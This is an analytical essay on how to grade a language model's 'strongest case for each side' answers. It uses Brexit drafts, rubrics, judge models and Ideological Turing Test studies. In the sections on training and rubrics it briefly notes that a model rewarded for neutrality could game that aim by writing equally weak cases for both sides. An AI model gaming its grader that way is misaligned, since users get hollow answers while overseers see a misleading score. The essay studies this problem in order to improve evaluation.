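# Grading a Language Model's Steelman by Whether the Position's Own Adherents Would Accept It

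## What is being graded when a model must give the strongest case for each side

People ask language models about abortion, immigration, taxes and war. The companies that build these models mostly want them to give a fair account of the positions people hold, with the best argument for each, rather than an opinion of their own. Debaters call the strongest honest case for a position a steelman, whether or not the person making it holds that position. A straw man is a distorted version of a position that is easier to reject than the one its holders defend. By one standard of fairness, a statement of a position is good if its adherents, the people who hold it, would accept it.

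This test is easy for two people to apply, because one can restate the other's view and the other can confirm or reject the restatement. A developer has to give a numerical score to each of thousands of answers, on hundreds of topics, with no adherents available to ask.

The example throughout is the prompt "Was the United Kingdom right to leave the European Union? Give the strongest case for each side." The country voted to leave in June 2016, by about 52 per cent to 48, and left in January 2020. Each side therefore has millions of living adherents and a decade of published argument, which is more than a grader can count on for most questions.

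### From a list of criteria to a grade

A rubric is a scoring list. Its author writes down requirements one at a time (each is a rubric criterion) and gives each a weight according to its importance. A grader then decides how far an answer meets each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The grade is the weighted average, where *w* stands for a weight and *s* for a score:

grade = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

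A short rubric for the example question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the year in which the UK left | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the economic cost of leaving | 2 | 1 |
| Presents the strongest case for each side | 5 | ? |

If the grader scores the third row 0.4, the answer gets (1 + 2 + 2) / 8, or about 0.63, while a score of 0.8 raises the total to (1 + 2 + 4) / 8, or about 0.88. Nobody would dispute the scores in the first two rows, but the third covers nearly everything that matters about the answer.

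Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often give the list to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and the criterion, and returns a score, which makes very large tests affordable. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow the behaviour documents their makers publish, includes a judge model's verdicts on answers from 16 models over a set of 2,360 prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests.

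Developers can use the resulting grade for evaluation or for training. In an evaluation they report it, perhaps next to the grades of rival models, and the model stays the same. In reinforcement learning they use it as a reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many thousands of repetitions, the model drifts towards answers the grader scores highly. A bad grader seems a good deal worse in training, where its mistakes become part of the model, than in an evaluation, where they make the reported results misleading.

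Anthropic has trained Claude in roughly this way since early 2024. Its "character training" uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This goal is reasonable, but a model could meet it by writing equally weak cases for both sides.

### Three drafts of the case for leaving

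Suppose a model has written three versions of the Leave half of the answer. Here is draft A:

> People voted to leave because they wanted fewer foreigners around them and missed the days when Britain ran an empire. They knew that leaving would make the country poorer, or did not care to find out. In return they got a feeling of national pride, which for many of them was worth the economic loss.

This is a straw man, even though it contains no insults, offers reasons, and describes something like what some Leave voters probably felt. It replaces their claim about who should govern the country with a description of their mood, and it is hard to imagine a Leave campaigner handing it out to voters.

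Draft B gives the reasons that Leave voters usually give:

> The people who make Britain's laws should answer to British voters. Inside the EU, other governments could outvote ours on a rule and it would still apply here. Free movement meant that no British government could set a limit on immigration from the rest of the EU, whatever it had promised at the election. We also paid more into the EU budget than we got back. Trade with Europe may be harder now, but control over our own laws, borders and money is worth that.

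Draft C is the sort of thing a political theorist might write:

> Voters govern themselves only if they can throw out whoever made a bad law and have the next majority repeal it. EU membership makes both hard. Repealing an EU law normally takes a proposal from the European Commission, which no electorate can dismiss, and then the agreement of most member governments and usually of the European Parliament. British voters who changed their minds could not repeal such a law on their own. Giving the European Parliament more power would not help much, because no Europe-wide public argues over the same questions and votes for the same parties. Leaving restores the link between an election and the law, which is a gain even if the laws turn out no better and the country somewhat poorer.

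Few voters put it like that. Draft C develops a theory to support the first sentence of Draft B and leaves out immigration and the budget.

There are three matching drafts for Remain. In Remain A, supporters of membership looked down on ordinary voters and wanted to keep their cheap builders and their houses in France. Remain B lists the familiar reasons: trade without customs checks with the country's nearest and largest market, the right to live and work in 27 other countries, and more weight in the world as part of a bloc. Remain C defends membership using the same value as Leave C. In this draft's argument, a medium-sized country's exporters must follow the rules of the big markets they sell to, whoever writes those rules. Membership gave British voters a share in writing them. Leaving replaced that share with a formal independence that changes less than it seems to, so voters now have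 less say over the rules they live under.

### Why "strongest" is hard to score

All three Leave drafts meet the criterion "mentions the economic cost of leaving." It is easy to grade because all the evidence is in the answer. A grader can point to the relevant sentence in each draft, and graders who disagree about British politics will still agree that it is there. But the criterion is nearly useless here, since the straw man gets full marks too.

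To judge whether a draft "presents the strongest case", a grader has to compare it with arguments that are not in the draft. They can mark B down for missing a stronger argument only if they know C or something like it, and they can see what is wrong with A only if they know what Leave voters think. A grader who had never talked to a Leave voter and found A plausible might give it a decent mark in good faith.

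The definition of a steelman doesn't specify who should find the case strong. Someone who voted Leave over immigration may find C interesting but still say it omits their reason for voting that way. A lecturer in political theory would probably rank C well above B. The definition somewhat favours C, since it requires strength rather than typicality. It also requires honesty. An inflated figure for the budget contribution would make B more persuasive but a worse steelman, so the grader needs to check facts as well as weigh arguments.

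A smaller problem is that averaging the scores for the two sides can hide a slant. If an answer about Brexit makes a weak case for Leave and a strong case for Remain, a grader might score them 0.2 and 1.0 and enter the average, 0.6. An answer with two mediocre cases would also get 0.6, even though it isn't badly slanted like the first. The rubric's author can avoid this by scoring each side under its own criterion or by using the lower of the two scores.

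A judge model will give a score even when the criterion is vague. It interprets the criterion based on its training, and the resulting score looks just like one for a clear criterion such as "gives the year". OpenAI described a similar problem with its Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks four candidate answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI built the Ranker to compare the Spec's principles with the preferences of people who had ranked the same answers. It warned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the ranking depends partly on which model interprets it. It added that the Ranker's earlier training on human preference data probably influences its interpretation. OpenAI's example was a line in the Spec about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which is close to the criterion discussed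 here.

### What the developers have asked for

If the phrase is vague, the documents where developers state their aims don't settle its meaning, because they differ on the key point.

The clearest statement of the standard is in Anthropic's post of November 2025. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, and it defines success as "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". The post ties this to the Ideological Turing Test, economist Bryan Caplan's name for a test of whether an outsider can pass for a believer. Anthropic also put this aim, with others, into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. By this standard, Leave A clearly fails and B seems to pass. C is less clear, because a Leave voter might well support it without recognizing it as their own view.

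Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have, left out the explanation. Its passage on political and social topics keeps the first half of the aim almost word for word, "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so". Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude, rightly, as fair and trustworthy, but a Remain voter can think Claude fair and still find its case for Remain thin.

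Anthropic may only have been trimming a long sentence, but the wording matters more here than in a blog post because the constitution is used in training. The web edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* opens by describing the document's role in training as crucial, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it to rank responses, among other things. A grader working from the constitution's passage alone would look for the "best case" and would have to decide what "best" means. The example traits in Anthropic's 2025 post don't settle this, because they cover objectivity, balance and nuance but don't mention the people who hold the view.

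OpenAI's wording has the same gap. Its Model Spec of 27 October 2025 told models to "present the strongest arguments for each position" and to divide attention among positions according to how widely people accept them and how well the evidence supports them (OpenAI, 2025), so the two sides need not get equal space. The instruction on dividing attention is hard to apply to Brexit, because the public split almost evenly while the evidence on, say, trade may favour one side.

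OpenAI's sample answers, printed alongside the rule, are a better guide to what it had in mind. The approved answer on raising taxes on the wealthy cites revenue for public services and richer people's ability to contribute as arguments in favor, and lower investment, slower growth and money moving abroad as arguments against. Another approved answer covers affirmative action with one sentence for each side. These are B drafts, fair and familiar but clearly weaker than the best that either side's writers have managed. Either OpenAI meant something milder than "strongest", or it wrote short examples to illustrate balance and didn't worry about strength. A rubric that copies the rule's wording will have the same ambiguity.

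On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that objectivity remains one of the firmer requirements, and that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The "strongest arguments" sentence comes from the 2025 text, so anyone who builds a rubric on it should cite that version.

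In one of the new examples that Mowshowitz reproduced, a user who has earlier called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. In the approved answer, supporters say the decision restores judicial responsibility and checks agency power, while critics say it weakens expert regulation and will bring more litigation. Each camp gets a description that it could plausibly have written, and the user's party does not affect the answer. But each side's view takes up only a single clause as printed, so the example illustrates fair description much better than it illustrates a strong case. These documents also state aims, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

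Of these passages, only the one in Anthropic's 2025 post says whose judgment decides whether a case is good enough, and it does not explain how to obtain that judgment for thousands of answers. A developer could recruit Leave and Remain voters and ask them how well the drafts for their own side state their view. A judge model could predict those voters' answers, or score the strength of the case directly, at a tiny fraction of the price. Or a human or machine grader could compare each draft with reference arguments collected in advance, usually from adherents or their best writers.

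## Sounding like an adherent, being endorsed by adherents and making the strongest case

A developer who recruits Leave voters as graders could ask them whether they think a Leave voter wrote the draft (indistinguishability), whether it states their view well (endorsement), or whether its argument is good (strength). A draft can do well on any one of these standards and badly on the other two, though people who write about fair argument often treat them as one.

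### Three questions for the same voter

Bryan Caplan's original proposal for the Ideological Turing Test, posted on Econlib (2011), uses indistinguishability from real adherents as its standard. Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives could not do the same for liberals. To test this, Caplan, a libertarian, proposed joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Random guessing would identify the impostor about one time in six, but Caplan set no pass mark. He only offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

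In Caplan's version, adherents are the judges. In the version on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, the judges are "outside observers", and the philosopher Michael Hannon, in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), allows a neutral judge. This change could let draft A pass after all. A commenter under Caplan's post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. Similarly, a panel of Remain voters might mistake draft A for an adherent's own writing.

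Caplan also described passing as the ability "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". Pablo, in *Ideological Turing test*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the test in nearly the same words. But the readers in the chat room only identify the impostor, so an impostor who argued clumsily would pass if the real liberals argued clumsily too.

The endorsement standard comes from a rule in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, and the blog post *Tools for thinking* reproduces the rule. Under this rule, you may criticize someone only after you have restated their position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way," then listed the points on which you agree and mentioned anything you have learned from them. Dennett credits the rule to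 Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist, though Psybertron's *Hold Your Definition* notes that this is Dennett's version of it.

Under Dennett's rule, the person whose position is restated knows that a critic wrote the restatement, and should prefer the critic's wording to their own, not merely accept it. Dennett had in mind a critic dealing with one person who can answer. A developer has to extend the rule to millions of Leave voters, who would give different answers.

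An argument is strong if a fair-minded reader could accept its premises, the premises support the conclusion, and it holds up against the other side's best reply. John Stuart Mill had this in mind in *On Liberty* (1859) when he wrote that people must know opposing arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form". Steelmanning aims at strength, and forum writers disagree about whether it or the Ideological Turing Test is the better habit. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* argues against Rob Bensinger, who had called steelmanning the niche skill. *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test* treats them as tools for different jobs, which seems right, since imitating adherents builds empathy and trust, while steelmanning finds out how good a case there is.

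### Slogans, flattery and draft C

Drafts A, B and C don't show every way the standards can separate, so here are two more Leave drafts. The first is made of slogans:

> Take back control. We never voted to be run from Brussels. They sell us more than we sell them, so they need us more than we need them. Leave means leave.

A Leave voter would easily believe that another Leave voter wrote this draft. Its one argument is poor, because trade with the EU made up a much larger share of Britain's economy than trade with Britain did of the EU's. The draft also fails Dennett's rule that adherents should wish they had thought of putting their position that way, because Leave voters have been repeating these words since 2016.

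The second is flattery:

> The people who voted Leave showed more courage and common sense than the experts who lectured them. They waited patiently for years while politicians ignored them. When their chance came, they trusted their own judgment and voted for the country they love.

Many Leave voters would warmly endorse that. But it gives no reason to think that leaving was right, and the word "they" suggests that the author isn't a Leave voter.

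Nobody has shown these drafts to a panel of Leave voters, so the entries below are predictions:

| Draft | Passes as a Leave voter's own | Leave voters endorse it | Argues well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the straw man | No | No | No |
| B, the usual reasons | Yes | Yes | Fairly well |
| C, the theorist's case | No | Some do | Yes |
| Slogans | Yes | Not as a good statement | No |
| Flattery | No | Yes | No |

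Draft C's problem is that good arguments can sound fake. In the comments under Caplan's post, David Friedman recalled a conversation from 1964, when he was a Harvard undergraduate who supported Barry Goldwater for president. A friendly stranger asked how he could. On issue after issue, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and couldn't immediately answer. Finally the stranger asked, tentatively, whether Friedman was defending these positions as a joke. The stranger didn't support Goldwater, so this wasn't quite Caplan's test, but a supporter who knew only the usual arguments might have wondered the same thing.

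Caplan expected to have the same trouble. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he listed the questions most likely to unmask him. Some were about current events, political moods and the vocabulary of present-day liberals, which have little to do with argument. Others asked directly for arguments, and he thought he would get carried away and forget that they also test whether you know what the group takes for granted. A language model told to give the strongest case is likely to make the same mistake.

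### Does a partisan voice make a case more persuasive?

An experiment with an older model offers some evidence on whether sounding like an adherent and arguing effectively go together. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed Americans short messages arguing for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. About half of these readers were Democrats and half were Republicans. The full sample of 4,955 people included a control group that read nothing.

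GPT-4 wrote some of the messages and professional political consultants wrote the rest. For some of its messages, GPT-4 was instructed to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican without using overt party cues. For the others, it was simply asked for a persuasive argument of the same length. Participants read one message on each issue and rated their support for the position on a 100-point scale.

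The partisan voice made little difference. When it matched the reader's own party, messages in favour of a position moved readers 1.23 points further than plain messages did (P = 0.258). Among messages against a position, the plain ones did better by 1.28 points (P = 0.244). Chance could easily produce differences that small. The matched voice seemed to do better than the plain one on only one issue, the claim that elections are rigged, where it gained 2.55 points, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

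This fits the idea that sounding partisan and being persuasive don't always go together, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-4 did not sound very partisan. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, readers attributed the Democratic role-play to a Democrat 51.1 per cent of the time, against 44.8 per cent for the plain messages. For the Republican role-play, the figures were 41.6 and 35.4 per cent. The role-play instruction therefore made readers only about six percentage points more likely to attribute a message to the intended party. A better imitation, or one with the party cues left in, might have persuaded more people. The data also date from late 2023, several generations of models ago.

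A newer experiment suggests that a model's influence depends on whether it argues at all. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people discussed a political topic with a model. The model's natural slant had no measurable effect on their attitudes when it talked about the topic in its ordinary way, but when it was instructed to argue a side, whether liberal or conservative, their attitudes moved clearly towards that side. Because the experiment compared arguing with discussing, it doesn't settle what a convincing partisan voice would add to an existing argument.

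Persuasiveness also differs from strength, partly because it depends on the speaker's reputation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 76,977 participants and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A steelman has to be honest, so a grader who only counted changed minds would sometimes pick the worse draft.

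All eight consultants in the 2023 experiment were Democrats. GPT-4's partisan messages beat theirs by 4.9 to 6.7 points on the three right-leaning positions but did not differ significantly on the left-leaning ones. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they had not obviously put in less effort. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the consultants may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe.

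### The argument for asking adherents

In *On Liberty*, Mill says you have to hear the other side's arguments from people "who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest". Hearing them from your own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached, isn't enough. GPT-4 complicates this view because it belongs to no party, yet it wrote right-leaning messages that beat the professionals'. But Mill also allowed for substitutes. He wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, we must imagine some and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up".

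A model writing a steelman is a devil's advocate in this sense. Adherents can't write every answer for it, but they may be the best people to check its work. The argument for using them goes like this:

1. Adherents know their own reasons better than anyone else does.
2. Adherents notice when someone distorts those reasons.
3. So when adherents accept a statement of their view, that is evidence that it is a good steelman.

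Mill's own chapter contains the best objection to premise 1. He says that once people stop arguing about a doctrine, they forget the grounds for it and often its meaning, and are left with "a few phrases retained by rote". His main example is the Christianity of his day. A Leave voter who took the view from their parents may know little more than the slogans. Adherents may also misjudge what other adherents think. GPT-4.1's instructions in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) included the claim that people tend to overestimate how much they agree with members of their own party.

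I think... the reply is fairly good, though.

Mill's complaint is about beliefs that no longer meet opposition. He writes that while a creed is still fighting for its place, even the weaker combatants know what they are fighting for, and people are still fighting about Brexit. The premise also requires only that adherents know their position better than outsiders do. A voter who could never write draft C may still know better than a stranger whether sovereignty or immigration decided their vote.

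Premise 2 is shakier. The economist Noah Smith attacked it in Noahpinion's *against ideological turing test* (2014). He took an answer about the axiom "Humans act" from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes Austrian economics. The answer made no sense to him, but he bet that with some rewording it would convince an Austrian judge, perhaps more easily than an answer from a sincere believer who had memorized less. He argued that an ideology has a limited set of questions and answers, which an impostor can learn without understanding.

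Adherents can also object to a statement's wording or style rather than its content. Smith complained that people mostly invoke the test to make opponents adopt their terminology. A commenter on his post, who had followed a yearly test between Catholics and atheists, thought that among well-informed people only emotion, emphasis and style still revealed who was pretending. A Leave voter might therefore reject a fair statement because of its tone, or accept an unfair one because it flatters them.

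One reply is to make the test harder. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* describes a version with long debates and expert questioners, in which the candidate may not leave out relevant information or make the other side look irrational. A candidate relying on memorized answers would probably run out of them. But a grader with a single written answer can't ask follow-up questions. A more modest reply is that adherents are good at noticing hostile distortions and less good at noticing friendly ones. Hannon's example of an obvious failure is a Democrat who says that Republicans voted for Donald Trump "because they are stupid". Draft A is a politer version of this, and Leave voters would notice. A developer can therefore learn more from adherents' rejection of a draft than from their approval.

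The step to the conclusion faces a different objection, familiar from discussion forums. Most people with strong political views don't have very strong arguments for them, because they haven't thought much about the counterarguments. A judge in an Ideological Turing Test would therefore have reason to suspect a careful, sophisticated case. The way to pass is to learn the typical arguments, which are often not the strongest. If this is right, a model trained to pass would learn to write draft B and avoid draft C.

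For Hannon's purposes that would hardly matter. He cares about empathetic understanding, which means seeing, from another person's point of view, what that person found worthwhile in a choice. One of his examples is someone who can't understand why anyone would consider voting for Brexit. He argues that such understanding has value even when nobody's beliefs become more accurate, and that it should often take priority over reasoned argument. He treats the test as a useful but imperfect check on such understanding. Draft B is a better answer than draft C for a user who asks why people voted Leave, because it is typical, but the user in the running example asked for the strongest case.

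Caplan would respond by choosing better-informed adherents. He wanted to compare people with doctorates with others who have doctorates. A panel of political theorists who voted Leave would probably find nothing odd about draft C. This works where such a panel exists, but it leaves out the ordinary voters whose view the model is supposed to state.

A simpler answer is to stop asking the judge who wrote the draft. Draft C arouses suspicion only because the judge is looking for an impostor. If a Leave voter is asked only whether the draft makes a good case for leaving, they can approve of an argument they would never have come up with, much as Dennett's rule intends.

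### Recognition plus a comparison

That suggests adherents should recognize the position as theirs and accept the argument as at least as good as the ones their own side makes. The first requirement keeps what is useful in the Ideological Turing Test without penalizing unfamiliar arguments, and the second tests the argument's strength.

To apply it, a developer could have Leave voters rate arguments for leaving from 0 to 10 without telling them who wrote which. The average rating they give to arguments by Leave writers is the baseline. A draft passes if most of the voters recognize the position and if

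average rating of the draft ≥ baseline

Draft A fails on recognition. The slogans pass on recognition but should fall below the baseline, provided the baseline contains anything better than slogans. Flattery is harder to handle, because people may give a high rating to a text they enjoyed. The question should therefore be about the reasons in the draft, and the flattering draft has none. Draft C should pass on recognition if voters are asked whether they hold the position, but it might not if they are asked whether the draft gives their main reason for holding it.

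Draft B probably passes if the developer takes the baseline from comments that ordinary Leave voters post online. If the baseline comes from the best essays that Leave supporters have published, B probably falls short and C has a chance. The word "strongest" in the prompt suggests using the essays. Even then, a draft that passes is only as good as the arguments Leave supporters have already made, and someone may later make a better one.

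## Setting the pass mark: what experiments with human imitators found

Caplan set no pass mark, so researchers who later ran versions of his test had to choose one, and the choice greatly affects the results. In one experiment, people wrote on behalf of a side they did not belong to. The pass rate for the same imitations was 32 per cent under one reasonable pass mark and 71 per cent under another.

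### Can readers pick out the impostors?

Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024), in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, tested directly whether readers could tell real partisans from imitators. In 2019 they recruited 902 Americans online, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans. Each wrote at least 100 words completing either "I'm a Republican because…" or "I'm a Democrat because…". The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and any writer who convinced a majority of readers earned a bonus. Then 746 other partisans each read 16 statements, a mix of real and fake from both parties, and marked each one as real or fake. They were paid more for getting more right.

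Democrats believed fake Democrats as readily as real ones, and Republicans did the same with fake Republicans. Readers were no better at spotting impostors in their own party than in the other. They also rated fake and real statements as equally partisan, so the impostors did not come across as half-hearted or exaggerated.

To separate readers' skill from their general willingness to believe people, the researchers used d-prime, a measure from signal detection theory. Here a hit means calling a real statement real, and a false alarm means calling a fake one real:

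d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.7) is about 0.52.

Suppose Leave voters read 50 genuine Leave statements and 50 fakes by Remain voters. If they call 35 of the genuine statements and 25 of the fakes real, their hit rate is 0.7, their false-alarm rate is 0.5, and d-prime is 0.52 − 0, or 0.52. They have a slight ability to spot fakes. If they call 35 of each kind real, d-prime is 0.52 − 0.52, or zero. Their hit rate is still 0.7, but they accept fakes at the same rate, so they show no ability to tell the two kinds apart.

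Readers from both parties scored about zero in the real experiment, and they answered "real" too often. This makes the majority rule behind the writers' bonus a lenient pass mark. If a panel judges 60 per cent of statements to be real, a typical fake wins a majority without being especially good. D-prime corrects for this tendency, but it measures a panel's performance across a whole set of statements, not its response to a single draft. To make a similar correction for draft B, a developer would have to compare the share of Leave voters who thought it genuine with the share who thought the same of genuine statements.

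The fakes did differ from the real statements. Most of the statistical methods Nichols tried on the texts did no better than chance, but one, a form of lasso regression (which picks the few most useful predictors from many), was right about 70 per cent of the time. If it made both kinds of error equally often, its d-prime was about 1.05. He later improved on this result by adding BERT, an early language model. These scores don't show whether the fakers used the wrong words or left out important reasons, and only missing reasons would make a fake a poor statement of the view.

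The researchers also gave 48 of the statements to ChatGPT in May 2024, when they believed the paid version ran on GPT-4. It accepted statements as genuine even more readily than the human readers did, including a fake in which the writer was plainly mocking transgender Democrats. That result is more than two years old and is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

### Are 100 words too easy to fake?

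A commenter under the post objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and asked why a paragraph should be much different. The commenter wanted readers to be able to ask questions, as in Caplan's version. Another, who had tried the online version, recognized one statement as real because it rambled and included a specific local anecdote. Looking for such details is a sensible way to catch a liar, but it doesn't test whether the writer understands the party's reasons.

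The experiment showed that the writers knew the familiar reasons for belonging to the other party, but it didn't test whether they could defend those reasons. Mastroianni and his co-authors accept that longer statements or live questions might expose more fakers. They add that real partisans might also struggle to write a convincing 1,000 words about their own beliefs, and that everyone might look suspicious under questioning. A harder test would therefore need to include genuine adherents, to show how often they fail it too.

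Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used a format closer to a conversation. They paired American students who held the same opinion on a topic such as abortion law, and assigned one of each pair to argue the opposite. The two then debated by text for 25 minutes. At least three other participants read each exchange and judged separately which debater, if either, was pretending and who had the better argument, and a debater had to do well on both to win.

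The judges could not ask questions, though the opponent's replies put some pressure on the pretender. The researchers wanted to know whether the exercise reduced hostility between opponents, so their results concern attitudes more than detection. But asking about authenticity and argument separately is useful when grading a steelman, since draft C might be judged less authentic but better argued. Only the question about authenticity has a known answer, and the researchers paid judges who agreed with the majority about which argument was better.

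Live questioning takes so long that studies tend to be small, which leaves their results statistically uncertain. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people chatted for up to ten minutes with someone they knew and with an impostor posing as that person. In one version, the impostor was a language-model system that drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. His friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. If they had been guessing, a result at least that far from half would come up about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26), so the system was statistically indistinguishable from the researcher. But 13 of 20 is also what you would expect if people could spot the system about two times in three. Wellyanto and colleagues treat the figure as only suggestive.

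If the pass mark is "readers did no better than chance", the easiest way for a careless developer to pass is to recruit very few readers. This is much less of a problem for the 2019 experiment, because its 746 readers made almost 12,000 judgments between them.

### Do adherents agree with the imitation?

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured endorsement instead of using a guessing game. They recruited 600 people in the UK through an online panel, 100 on each side of each of three topics (Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism). Each person gave three reasons for their own side and three for the other. The instructions were to imagine chatting with, say, a vegan, and to write down three reasons that person might give.

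This produced 1,200 arguments per topic. A different group of 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each topic, then rated 60 arguments each without being told who had written them. Every argument got ratings from ten people on each side, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Only the ratings from people who held the position being argued count towards a pass.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two pass marks. Under the absolute criterion, an imitation passes if an adherent gives it "agree" or "strongly agree", which means a 6 or a 7. Under the relative criterion, its rating must at least equal the baseline (adherents' average for their own side's arguments), rounded to the nearest whole point. In symbols, with *r* for the rating and *b* for the baseline:

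absolute pass: r ≥ 6

relative pass: r ≥ b, rounded to the nearest whole number

The table sets each group's imitations beside the baseline of the side it was imitating.

| Who wrote the imitations | Position they argued | Average rating | Baseline | Absolute pass | Relative pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
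| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| Leave voters | For Remain | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | For Leave | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

Vegans appear to be by far the worst imitators in the study on the absolute criterion. They passed 32 per cent of the time when they wrote as non-vegans, while non-vegans passed 71 per cent of the time when they wrote as vegans. The vegans' low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that they don't understand why other people eat meat.

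When each group's imitations are compared with the arguments they imitated, vegans writing as non-vegans were the best imitators of all six groups. Non-vegans gave their imitations an average of 4.46, almost the same as the 4.49 they gave arguments from their own side. Both scores are about halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". Non-vegans rated pro-vegan arguments slightly higher, at 4.55, while vegans rated arguments from their own side at 6.00, or "agree". The vegan imitators' low absolute score therefore reflects how lukewarm the non-vegan raters were.

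Brand and colleagues also examined whether people who pass think better of their opponents, and on veganism the result depended on the criterion. Under the absolute criterion, 70 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, which allows for how non-vegans rate their own side, the gap nearly disappeared, with figures of 58 and 56 per cent.

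That seems a strong argument for the relative criterion, but the criterion has its own weakness. The non-vegan baseline of 4.49 rounds down to 4, so an argument passes if a non-vegan neither agrees nor disagrees with it. Calling that endorsement is a stretch. Many people who eat meat have never felt a need to justify it, and they may not have a view for the imitator to capture.

### How rounding moves the threshold

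If the non-vegans' baseline rating of their own side had been 4.51 instead of 4.49, it would have rounded up to 5, raising the pass mark by a whole point on the seven-point scale. Only arguments rated "somewhat agree" or better would then have passed, and the vegans' pass rate would have been somewhere between 32 and 71 per cent.

Rounding probably matters for Brexit as well. The researchers describe their results as proportions of arguments, but they seem to have scored each rating separately, since their statistical models include a term for the individual rater. Ratings are whole numbers, so only a 6 or a 7 reaches the Leave baseline of 5.23. With the baseline rounded to 5, every "somewhat agree" also passes. Without rounding, the relative criterion would be the same as the absolute one for Brexit, and the pass rate would fall from 66 per cent to 44 for Remain voters and from 64 to 46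 for Leave voters.

One row of the table doesn't fit the stated rule. The baseline for vaccine opponents, 5.57, should round up to 6, which would make the two criteria identical for the people imitating them. But the published pass rates under the two criteria differ, at 49 and 54 per cent. The gap is too small to affect the general picture.

Comparing average ratings with the unrounded baseline is safer. By that stricter standard, all six groups fell short, though four missed by about a quarter of a point or less. The vaccine groups did worst, with opponents writing as supporters missing by three quarters of a point.

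A pass rate is also hard to interpret without the pass rate for genuine arguments, because Leave voters don't agree with everything other Leave voters write. A 66 per cent pass rate for Remain voters would be excellent if genuine Leave arguments passed 70 per cent of the time, but mediocre if they passed 90 per cent of the time. Brand and her co-authors leave open whether their figures show that people succeed or fail at imitating the other side.

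### Agreeing with a reason and thinking it a good one

The raters said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each statement as a reason for or against the position, not whether the reason was good, valid or true. The researchers chose this wording to match the writers' task of guessing what the other side might say. They wanted to test whether people know the range of reasons their opponents hold, rather than whether they can construct the single best one.

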